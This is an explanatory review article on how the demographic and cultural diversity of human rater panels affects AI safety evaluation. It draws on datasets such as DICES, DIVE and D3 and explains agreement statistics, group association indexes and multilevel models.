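# Rater diversity and disagreement in AI evaluation: how far varied panels widen the range of values covered

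## What raters do and what it means to cover a value

Human evaluation of AI systems means paying people to judge whether a system's output is harmful, or how good it is. Developers rely on it because no instrument measures whether an answer demeans someone. These people are called raters (or annotators, in many papers), and the raters whose judgments count towards one evaluation make up its panel. Raters often disagree, and some of the disagreement is related to their backgrounds. Several research groups have therefore recruited panels of mixed age, gender, ethnicity or country, hoping they will notice kinds of harm that a uniform panel overlooks. Whether they do depends a good deal on what the raters are asked to do.

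### The rating task

Raters judge one item at a time, such as a question and a chatbot's reply, or a prompt and the image a model generated from it. They read written instructions and a fixed list of harm categories, look at the item and fill in a short form. Flagging an item means marking it as harmful or unsafe.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such task in full. It presents a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, from the non-profit association MLCommons. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm. Each category has a short definition of what a chatbot's reply may and may not contain. For example, a reply may describe a violent crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse one. Further rules cover awkward cases, such as a story a user has asked for, in which one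 bank robber can urge on another but the chatbot speaking for itself must not encourage a robbery. Three raters mark each sampled reply as violating or nonviolating, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Raters need not say which category a reply violates, so the label does not show whether they objected to the same thing or to three different things.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe it as common practice to collect three to five responses per item and merge them into one before sharing the data. Employing more raters doesn't necessarily mean collecting more ratings per item. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a study of harmful images and captions, 20 people took part, but only three rated each sample, and the majority decided. Even the narrow task of telling two models apart often requires more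 ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. Large panels are rare. Exceptions include the 123 people who each rated all 350 conversations in one part of the *DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), and the varied groups who judged generated images for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025).

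The labels have several uses, and in each one a rater's judgments affect how AI systems handle items the rater never saw. MLCommons uses its labels to tune a group of AI models that then grade chatbots automatically, because people cannot read every reply. Other labels train safety filters, models that read a conversation and block or report what they classify as unsafe. *Aegis2.0*, by Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training data for such filters. A team of 12 raters labelled the conversations, and each conversation received at least three ratings. The raters agreed about 74% of the time, and a majority vote again decided between safe and unsafe. In a third use, raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers that people preferred. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, T.Y.S.S and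 Plank (2025), the major public preference datasets hold either one rater's choice or one consensus label per example.

Some newer pipelines have AI models label data before human raters see it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three commercial language models to label each conversation and accepted the label when all three agreed, as they did for 20,133 samples. Human raters reviewed the other 12,327 using strict category definitions. If all three models missed a harm in the same way, no human rater of any background would have had a chance to catch it.

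### Items caught and values raised

A value dimension is one respect in which an output can be better or worse, such as fairness, dignity, honesty or physical safety. A panel's coverage of these dimensions could mean two different things.

- **Item coverage** is the share of harmful items that the panel flags, within whatever kinds of harm it is asked about.
- **Dimension coverage** is the share of relevant value dimensions that at least one rater raises.

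Suppose a company asks a panel to check an image generator's output for violence. The panel flags all forty violent images, so item coverage is complete. One of the nonviolent images shows a boy kneeling in a school corridor while his classmates film him and laugh, and no rater mentions humiliation. If the values at stake in these images are physical safety, dignity, privacy and fairness, the panel has raised one of the four. Some of the violent images may also humiliate the people in them, but the panel flagged those for the blood, so the list of flagged images doesn't show the second problem. A developer who retrains the generator to leave out blood could therefore get excellent results while the generator still produces images like the one of the boy.

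AILuminate's definition of hate allows a reply to demean or dehumanise people on any ground other than their sensitive personal characteristics, and gives profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples of permitted grounds. Three careful raters who read a reply ridiculing a former prisoner would therefore have to agree that it was nonviolating, unless it broke the rule for another category. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge limits of this sort and name bias as a hazard that the benchmark leaves out. They wanted a minimum standard that many companies could accept, which is a reasonable aim but different from finding every value at stake.

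Raters for *Aegis2.0* worked from 12 core categories but could also choose "Other" and describe the risk in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these entries into nine further categories, including manipulation, fraud and malware, though they note that few samples fall into them. This increased dimension coverage without any change in the panel. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the raters themselves, since the designers also gave them a set of possible extra categories to choose from.

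Most research measures item coverage. The best evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from a review of benchmarks rather than of rater studies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 of them (81%) as tests of risks that their makers had defined beforehand. Only two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated. Raters who label data for a typical benchmark therefore work only with the risks its makers defined.

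The imbalance has a practical cause. Researchers can count item coverage once they have a set of items and a reference verdict on each, perhaps from experts. To measure dimension coverage, they would need a complete list of the relevant values to divide by, and nobody has one. If a value is missing from the form, the raters' comments and the researchers' own thinking, the data won't show that it is missing. Dimension coverage is therefore harder to measure, and it is also what people mostly hope varied panels will improve.

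The distinction affects how to interpret any finding that one group of raters flags more than another. The group may simply be stricter, meaning more ready to flag harm of any kind. If one rater flags twice as many images as a colleague in every category, whether violent, insulting or misleading, adding her to the panel will raise item coverage, but a lower threshold for everyone might have done the same. Selective flagging means flagging some kinds of item more than others do, beyond what strictness explains. A rater who flags no more than her colleagues overall, yet flags most of the images in which someone is ridiculed, contributes something that a lower threshold would not. Only this second pattern suggests that the panel now covers a new value, and it doesn't prove it, since she may not be able to say what bothered her, or the form may have no place to explain.

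A rater can also hold a value and fail to apply it because it isn't salient, meaning that it isn't on their mind when they judge, even though they would endorse it if reminded. Nearly anyone would agree that filming a humiliated child is wrong. But after an hour of checking images for knife wounds, a rater who believes this may glance at the corridor scene, see no wounds and move on.

### Disagreement as error and as information

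The older assumption in the field is that each item has one correct label, so if two raters disagree about whether to flag it, one of them is wrong. The remedy is to collect several ratings and aggregate them, which means combining them into one verdict by a rule such as a majority vote or an average. This works well for real mistakes. If each of three raters independently misclicks on one item in ten, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But by the same arithmetic, if one rater in ten sincerely sees a harm that the others do not, a majority of three will report it only 2.8% of the time.

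On the other view, disagreement is informative because raters may be answering correctly from different values. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors from other disagreement by their cause. Errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and better training or design can reduce them. They call the remaining disagreement human label variation and argue that dataset makers should preserve it for its own sake. They cite Zhang and colleagues' analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

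That makes it hard to defend treating all disagreement as noise, but the disagreement that isn't noise doesn't always reflect a difference in values. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, recalls an older argument by Aroyo and Welty that raters often split because the item is ambiguous. Two people with identical values can read the same sarcastic reply in two ways. A split vote therefore needs a closer look before anyone counts it as evidence of varied values.

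Which view makes sense depends partly on what raters were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply someone else's rule, from descriptive tasks, in which they report their own view. To show how much the choice matters, they had 60 British crowd workers, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second was asked to set personal feelings aside and judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with a one-sentence definition instead of the guidelines.

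| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rule | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) is a measure of inter-rater reliability, which means agreement among raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. With P₀ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the chance agreement,

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

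so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters here. Agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but together with a κ of 0.20 it implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, because most of the labels given were the same one.

The third group had a definition to work from, but its members still disagreed as much as people reporting their feelings, and over much the same posts. A short rule seems to leave raters to rely on their own views, even if nobody intends that. The absolute figures deserve less weight because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which earlier raters had split, in order to provoke disagreement.

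When raters apply a rule, a κ of 0.20 is a sign that the rule is unclear or that people are misapplying it, and either problem should be fixed. When raters report their own views, the same κ mostly indicates how contested the subject is, and pushing it up would defeat the purpose of the survey. High reliability is evidence that raters applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule includes every value that matters, as the case of the ridiculed prisoner shows.

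Developers still have good reasons to want rules. A company that must moderate millions of messages needs one consistent policy, and outsiders can read a written policy and object to it. Many firms use policy raters, who are trained to apply the developer's written safety rules. AILuminate's raters likewise follow its standard "regardless of personal views and beliefs". Rules can limit dimension coverage, however, because under a rule that leaves no gaps, a varied panel can raise only what the rule's writers thought of. Real rules do leave gaps, which raters fill with personal judgment, so Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse raters even for prescriptive work.

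Own-view tasks avoid that limit but are limited by panel size. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. Nine of the 11 hate speech and abuse datasets they examined had about five raters per item or fewer. They could not place two of the 11 clearly in either style. The later *Aegis2.0* also mixes the two styles, because its raters had detailed category rules but were also told to notice whether a text made them uncomfortable.

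### Where a value can drop out

For an evaluation to cover humiliation, the panel must first include someone who cares enough about it to object. That person must also have it in mind while rating, which depends on its salience. At least one item has to show humiliation, and the form has to offer a category or a blank space in which to report it. If all this happens and one rater raises the value, it counts towards dimension coverage. Aggregation can still remove it from the final label if, for example, two other raters saw nothing wrong.

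The value has to pass every step, so the chances multiply. If r is the chance that it passes recruitment, and s, f and a are its chances at salience, at items and form, and at aggregation, each given that it passed the earlier steps, then the chance that it shows in the final verdict is r × s × f × a. With invented figures of 0.5 for each of the first three and 0.2 for aggregation, that chance is 2.5%. Raising r to 0.9 through better recruitment increases it to 4.5%, which is nearly double but still low. If the form has no place for humiliation, f is zero and the make-up of the panel makes no difference.

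## Which groups of raters flag which harms

A mixed panel can widen coverage only if the people it adds flag something that the others would have passed. Researchers first looked for such differences in text, and Aroyo and colleagues mention two early results. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) found that raters' first language, age and education affected how well models detected hate speech and abuse. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found that African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people who identified with neither group.

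Measuring where groups of raters differ, and by how much, takes many more ratings per item than most datasets have. With the usual three to five ratings, an item may have one Black rater or none. If that rater alone flags the item, nobody can tell whether the reason is her background or her personal taste. Two datasets, DICES for text and DIVE for images, have enough ratings per item to allow a better comparison.

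### Two large panels

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The larger of its two parts has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. The smaller part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. They dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men; by ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The published analysis concentrates on the smaller part, so it includes little comparison of Indian and American raters.

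Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A yes to any question counted as a flag. Even with this broad definition, only 33% of the ratings were flags, while just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

*Whose View of Safety?* presents DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. Of these pairs, 450 involve bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence. They come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produce harmful images, such as "beautiful secretary". The 637 raters fall into 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands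 and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters gave each pair two scores on a five-point scale, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful others would find it.

DIVE's designers wanted images whose safety people dispute. Each pair in the original collection already had six judgments, one from the participant who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. Within each combination of harm and topic, they first took pairs with three unsafe votes, then those with two, then four, then one, until they had enough. Evenly split pairs soon ran out. In the final thousand, 527 pairs have two to four unsafe votes. Another 366 have only the submitter's unsafe vote, because all five policy raters judged the image safe. Just 55 have all six, compared with 2,308 of the original 5,219.

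The groups therefore had more room to differ than they would on images that nearly everyone condemns or accepts. The selection also makes it hard to compare the new panel with policy raters. Most policy raters had not flagged 759 of the 1,000 pairs, so almost any new panel would look strict by comparison. In DICES, the trained raters were stricter. In 30% of conversations, safety experts flagged what most of the crowd called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Neither dataset alone shows whether varied panels are stricter or more lenient than trained staff.

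DIVE recruited only raters who lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education, which limits the panel's diversity. Its demographic labels are also broad. "East Asian" includes people who described themselves as Middle Eastern, "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians, and "Gen X" covers everyone aged 44 or over.

Everyone in DIVE had also agreed beforehand to take part in studies with harmful content, and could skip any image after reading its prompt. The ratings therefore leave out people who can't bear to look at violent images, who may well be the most inclined to flag them. DIVE's quality checks also selected raters who chose "not harmful" very often for manual review. This is a sensible way to find careless raters, but it may also have removed a few who were sincerely lenient.

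Three papers analyse ratings from the same experiment, DIVE, so they do not independently confirm one another. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier analysis with the same group averages and main effect sizes. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 637 raters to study how people reason about harm. Its averages are about 9% lower than those in the other two papers throughout, as would happen if they included the five harmless images that each rater saw as an attention check. DICES has its own raters and items, though several researchers, including Aroyo, Díaz and Prabhakaran, worked on both datasets.

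### How far apart the groups are

When raters in DIVE scored harm to themselves, women gave higher scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters. *Whose View of Safety?* expresses each gap as the probability that a score from one group exceeds a score from the other. It compares ratings on the same topic from raters who match on the other demographic traits.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
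|---|---|---|
| Woman's score above man's | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black rater's score above White rater's | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z rater's score above Gen X rater's | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. These figures are easy to misread, however, because two people using a five-point scale often give the same score. They come from the Mann–Whitney test, which in its usual form counts a tie as half a win. If W is a woman's score and M a man's, the published figure is then

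A = P(W > M) + ½ P(W = M).

Neither *Whose View of Safety?* nor Rastogi and colleagues' paper specifies how it treats ties, and the latter describes the statistic only as "roughly" the probability of a higher score. The age comparison makes it fairly clear that ties count as half. Gen Z and Gen X have almost the same average, 0.97 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the figure for them is 0.503. When two groups have the same distribution of scores on a five-point scale, at least one comparison in five is a tie, so each group scores higher in at most 40% of comparisons. Counting ties as half brings each group's figure to 0.5.

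So it is wrong to say that a woman's score is higher than a man's 55% of the time. The three possible outcomes (woman higher, man higher, tie) have to add up to 1, and a little algebra then gives

P(W > M) − P(M > W) = 2A − 1.

When A = 0.55, the woman's score is higher than the man's in ten more of every hundred comparisons than the reverse. If 40 of the hundred were ties, for example, the woman's score would be higher in 35 and the man's in 25. The same difference is 14 in a hundred for Black over White raters and six in a thousand for Gen Z over Gen X.

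The gender and ethnicity gaps are real but modest, and many men are stricter than many women. The age gap is statistically significant but close to zero. Rastogi and colleagues nevertheless list Gen Z raters among those more likely to flag images as unsafe. With about 32,000 ratings, a test can detect differences too small to matter. The published analysis adjusts for topic and demographics but not for the individual rater, even though each person supplied about 50 ratings. Each age band has about 212 raters, so if one of them had given every image a 4 instead of averaging 1, the band's average would have risen by 0.014, more than the difference between 0.97 and 0.96.

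The differences between groups may not be the same size in other datasets, because DIVE measured them mainly on contested images. It left out most of the images that all six earlier judges had called unsafe, and the groups would probably have differed less on those.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

All the gaps shrink when raters judge how harmful others would find an image. The average scores, again from 0 to 4, show how.

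| Group | Harm to oneself | Harm to others | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

On average, raters in every group expect others to be more upset than they are themselves. Men's scores rise more than women's from the question about harm to themselves to the one about harm to others, so the gap between men and women falls from 0.23 to 0.09. The gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20 because Black raters' scores rise the least of any group. The order of the groups also changes. Black raters have the highest average for harm to themselves, while South Asian raters have the highest for harm to others, by a small margin. Latinx raters have one of the lowest averages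 for harm to themselves and one of the highest for harm to others.

A rater can know about a harm without feeling it. Suppose a man rates the offensiveness of an image of a sexualised secretary as 0 for himself and 3 for others. He isn't offended, but he expects others to be. A form that asked only about his own reaction would miss this, and the developer might then recruit more women to learn something the men already knew. Some apparent differences in what groups notice are therefore differences in what bothers them.

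Asking raters about others is not a substitute for using varied raters. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody told the raters who "others" were. One person may have pictured the general public, another an easily shocked relative, and a third the people in the image. A rater can also guess that an image will offend somebody without knowing whom or why. A high score for others may therefore raise item coverage without adding a value dimension.

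Wang and colleagues report an average agreement score of 0.568 when raters judged harm to themselves and 0.658 when they judged harm to others, where higher means more agreement. But their text describes the personal ratings as more consistent, which contradicts these scores. If the scores are right, raters partly share an idea of what other people find offensive and differ more in their own reactions.

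### Stricter, or alert to different harms

A group's average flagging rate doesn't show whether its raters are stricter in general or selective about what they flag. For women, the evidence points mostly to general strictness. In a simulation of small panels drawn from DIVE, women flagged more than men in all three kinds of harm, and they usually also flagged what the men flagged.

The case for something more than strictness is better for Black raters. *Whose View of Safety?* measures how far a group has a view of its own with an index,

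GAI = IRR / XRR,

where GAI stands for group association index, IRR is inter-rater reliability within the group, and XRR is the same kind of agreement between the group's members and everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. For this analysis the researchers used the higher of each rater's two scores.

Of the ten broad groups (two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities), only Black raters have an index that remains significant after correction for the number of tests, and it is only 1.12. Younger Black raters are more distinctive, with indexes of 1.38 for Gen Z and 1.29 for Millennials. The index for Black raters in Gen X is 1.06, which isn't significant, and the index for Gen Z as a whole is 1.04. A panel balanced separately by age and ethnicity could therefore include too few young Black raters for their shared view to be noticed.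 None of the six combinations of gender and age has a significant index.

The ratios make agreement within groups look stronger than it is. Black Gen Z raters, the most cohesive group, have an internal reliability of 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. They still disagree with each other a great deal, so no single member could represent the rest.

A high index doesn't show whether a group is simply stricter either. If one group scored every image a point higher than everyone else, its members would agree with one another more than with outsiders, even though they would all rank the images in the same order. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it compares only the order. *Whose View of Safety?* reports generally lower rank correlations between Black raters and most of the other groups, which suggests that they see different images as the worst ones. Careless or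 inconsistent rating could also lower the correlations. That is a serious possibility for Black men in Gen X, who have the lowest average correlation of all, because Black Gen X raters don't agree with one another unusually well. It is less likely for the younger Black raters, who do agree unusually well with one another, so they are the best candidates in DIVE for a group that flags selectively.

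DICES is little help in checking this, since the group findings that Aroyo and colleagues discuss concern agreement within groups. Latine raters agree with one another significantly more than other groups do, as measured by inter-rater reliability. When the measure is the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters score higher than other groups and multiracial raters score lower. The two measures can differ because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have a large majority on most items but little agreement beyond chance. In DIVE, Latinx raters have an internal reliability of 0.25, which is about average, so the one clear finding about their agreement in text did not recur with images. It is unclear whether this is due to the change of medium or to DICES having only 22 Latine raters.

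### Whether people flag harm to their own group

A natural explanation for these group differences is that people are quicker to notice harm to people like themselves. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) summarises a study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) as showing that closeness to a social group makes harms aimed at that group seem more severe. If this were the main reason for the differences, a developer could decide whom to recruit by listing the people its system might insult.

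Wang and colleagues used the DIVE ratings to test one possible reason why the gap between harm to oneself and harm to others is smaller for women than for men. The sexual images mostly showed women, so women may have seen themselves in them and felt more of the harm personally. If those images accounted for the difference between women's and men's gaps, removing them should have shrunk it considerably or reversed it. When Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related pairs, the difference fell from 0.155 to 0.140, so about nine-tenths of it remained.

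In the same analysis by race, White raters' gap was 0.071 larger than that of non-White raters. With 200 pairs about race or nationality removed, the difference was 0.074. Seeing one's own group in the images does not seem to explain either result.

The test covers only the gap between two scores, not how often a group flags, so women could react more strongly to images of women on both questions and leave the gap unchanged. Removing images by topic is also a crude way to remove identities, because an image in the violence category can still show a woman. The race comparison has a further weakness because it combines four groups that behave quite differently. In Wang and colleagues' averages, the gap is 0.14 for Black raters and 0.39 for Latinx raters, compared with 0.34 for White raters. Much of the overall contrast comes from Black raters, but the test did not examine whether they respond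 differently to images of Black people in particular.

One item does suggest that personal experience matters. Its prompt contained a racial slur for Black people, and every non-Black rater called the resulting image unsafe, while every Black rater called it safe. Each prompt-image pair received about 32 ratings, so probably only six or so Black raters rated this one, and Wang and colleagues don't establish why they disagreed with everyone else. Still, the item shows that the people a slur refers to can be more lenient about a particular use of it than outsiders. Adding Black raters to that panel in the hope of more flags would have lowered the share of unsafe ratings.

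Kim and colleagues report a result that seems to support the own-group explanation. Four raters with experience of disability scored 175 prompts about disabled people, and each gave their highest scores to the categories that matched their own experience. But the evidence is thin, because Kim and colleagues report this in one sentence without statistics, and all three of them were among the project's annotators. It also fits badly with their finding that the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. That leaves little room for raters with different disabilities to favour different categories. Their median scores, however, ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5. Similar rankings with such different medians suggest that the raters differed in strictness.

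The two studies may not directly conflict. Wang and colleagues looked at averages over hundreds of images, few of which may depend on inside knowledge, while Kim and colleagues' prompts all described situations that a rater might have lived through. A fairer test would compare raters who share the identity shown in an item with raters who don't, and make the same comparison on items that show someone else. Only a larger difference on the first set would be evidence that people are especially alert to harm to their own group. DIVE holds many of the ratings this would need for Black raters, because its prompts mention Black people more often than any other ethnic group. But a keyword search of its thousand prompts found only ten that referred to disability, so DIVE would be of very little use for testing disabled raters.

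## What explains the differences between raters

Two randomly chosen halves of any rater pool will differ a little, because one will happen to contain more raters who are strict. A gap between older and younger raters, for example, needs an explanation only if it is larger than the gap expected from a random split. A larger gap could come from the raters' experience, their values or how readily they flag anything.

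### Telling a pattern from chance

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group association index, the ratio of agreement inside a group to agreement with outsiders, and a test of whether a result could be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, but here one person supplies many ratings and many people rate the same item. The researchers therefore keep each rater's answers and shuffle the age, gender and ethnicity profiles among the raters. They measure agreement again, repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a random group shows higher agreement than the real one. If that happens in 12 shuffles out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.012. Anyone who tests 40 groups at the usual 5% threshold should still expect about two false positives, so the researchers also mark which results remain significant after a correction for the number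 of tests.

*Whose View of Safety?* gives slightly different values of the index for DIVE in its tables and its prose (1.39 and 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters, for example), but this hardly matters. Its explanation of Black raters' high value is more confusing. It cites "high XRR" (agreement with outsiders) and "low IRR" (agreement within the group), which would make the index low. Its table shows the reverse, with 0.26 inside the group and 0.23 with outsiders, as a high value requires under the definition in *GRASP*.

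The index is the ratio of a group's internal agreement to its agreement with outsiders. Black Gen Z raters have an ordinary level of agreement with outsiders, so their high index comes from agreement with one another. For Black raters of all ages together, the statistically reliable result is their low agreement with outsiders.

A ratio can also be large when both its parts are small. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media posts for a dataset known as D3. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere, a region that includes China, have an index of 2.23 in this dataset, but their agreement is only 0.14 with one another and 0.06 with everyone else.

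In the smaller part of DICES, only the nine White men have an index that remains significant after the correction, at 1.26. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute their cohesion to a preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the pool. That can't be the whole explanation, since inter-rater reliability already discounts agreement that arises because one answer is common. Still, nine people with the same threshold for "unsafe" will agree on borderline conversations more than a mixture of strict and lenient raters will. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend diversifying first along the demographic axis that contains the group with the highest index. For DICES that axis is race combined with gender, because of these nine rather lenient men, but adding more people like them would probably lower item coverage.

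An index well below 1 suggests that a demographic label doesn't identify a group with a shared view. The nine Asian women in DICES have an index of 0.54 because they agreed with one another less than with everyone else, though this result isn't significant after the correction. No single attribute matters in every task, so results from one task are a poor guide to whom to recruit for another. Age made no detectable difference in DICES, but in D3 the youngest raters were significantly more cohesive than expected by chance and the middle-aged ones less so.

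### How much identity explains

A group can have a pattern of its own that accounts for very little of the variation between people. To estimate how much it accounts for, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + group effects + rater effect + item effect + error.

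In symbols, the rating that rater i gives to item j is

H_ij = β₀ + β·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

Here G_i records the rater's groups, and β is how far each group departs from the baseline β₀. The rater effect u_i is how far this person departs from what their groups would predict, v_j is how harmful raters in general find the item, and ε_ij is the remaining error. Suppose the baseline is 1.0, a particular image adds 1.5, and women score 0.2 higher than men. The model predicts a score of 3.1 from a woman who usually scores 0.4 above other women. If she gives the image a 3, the error is −0.1.

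Saakyan and colleagues first fit the model without groups and note how much the rater effect varies from person to person. Then they add the groups and see how much that variance shrinks:

share explained = (σ²_without − σ²_with) / σ²_without,

where σ² is the variance of u. They did this once with demographics (age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity) and once with cultural zone. A zone is a set of countries with similar histories and similar answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and value. Their search produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets had both demographics and a country for each rater. Besides DIVE, D3 and the larger part of DICES, these were CulturalFrames, PRISM, NLPositionality, CREHate and a study of the severity of harmful topics.

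| Dataset | What people rated | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES (larger part) | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3 | Social media posts | 0.8% | 5.2% |
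| CREHate | Toxic text | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

CulturalFrames greatly raises the average for cultural zone, which would be 3.2% without it. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged their own set of images, so it's hard to distinguish a stricter culture from a more offensive set. The average for demographics depends less on any one dataset, although the 10.5% for NLPositionality isn't statistically significant and D3 doesn't record ethnicity.

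Even taken at face value, these averages mean that a rater's age, gender and ethnicity leave about 95% of the variance between raters unexplained, and that variance is only part of the variance in ratings. Davani and colleagues found something similar using a different method. In D3, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of all variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

Culture and demographics seem to explain different parts of the variation. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics, the variance between raters fell by a further 4.64% on average, nearly as much as zone explained on its own. A panel from a single country may therefore lack views that are common elsewhere, even if its members vary widely in age, gender and ethnicity. The exception was DIVE, where zone explained nothing beyond demographics, but all its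 raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Predicting a person and describing a group

If identity explains so little, perhaps it shouldn't guide recruitment. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Demographics* whether a language model could learn the link between who people are and how they rate. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. One was the smaller part of DICES. The basic version of the model received only the text. Other versions also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number from which the model could learn that person's habits, or both.

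When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small gain from demographics mainly to people with unusual combinations of traits. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would.

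This is good evidence against predicting a person's ratings from demographics, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. The DICES part has only 104 raters, and Orlikowski and colleagues had to hold some of them back to test the model on new people. The model therefore had only a few Black women or older men to learn from, and could easily have missed a weak pattern.

A trait that barely predicts how strict an individual rater is can still mark a real difference between group averages. If two groups are the same size and membership explains 5.25% of the variance in strictness, their averages lie 0.46 standard deviations apart (2 × √0.0525). If strictness also follows a bell curve within each group, and a developer picks one person at random from each, the person from the stricter group will be stricter only 63% of the time. With three people from each, the stricter group will have the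 higher average 72% of the time, and with 50 from each, 99%.

Orlikowski and colleagues' objection therefore matters a great deal for the usual panel of three to five, where one person has to represent a whole group, but much less for DIVE's averages over more than a hundred people. Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual habits and moral values predict ratings better than demographics do, and defend demographics as a proxy mainly because the alternatives are expensive to collect.

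Dimension coverage is also easier to achieve than a representative average, because a value is covered once one person raises it. Suppose 30% of one group would object to a certain kind of humiliation, but only 10% of another. Three recruits from the first group have a 66% chance of including someone who objects (1 − 0.7³), compared with 27% for three from the second. Most members of both groups would not object, so identity would be a poor guide to any one recruit's response. Recruiting from the first group would still more than double the chance of hearing the objection.

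### Recruiting by values or past ratings

If identity matters only because it tends to go with certain values, a developer could ask about the values directly. Davani and colleagues did this by having all participants complete a questionnaire after rating. Its 36 statements covered six moral concerns: care (sparing others harm), equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then estimated how much of the link between region and ratings each concern explained. Only care and purity explained a significant part.

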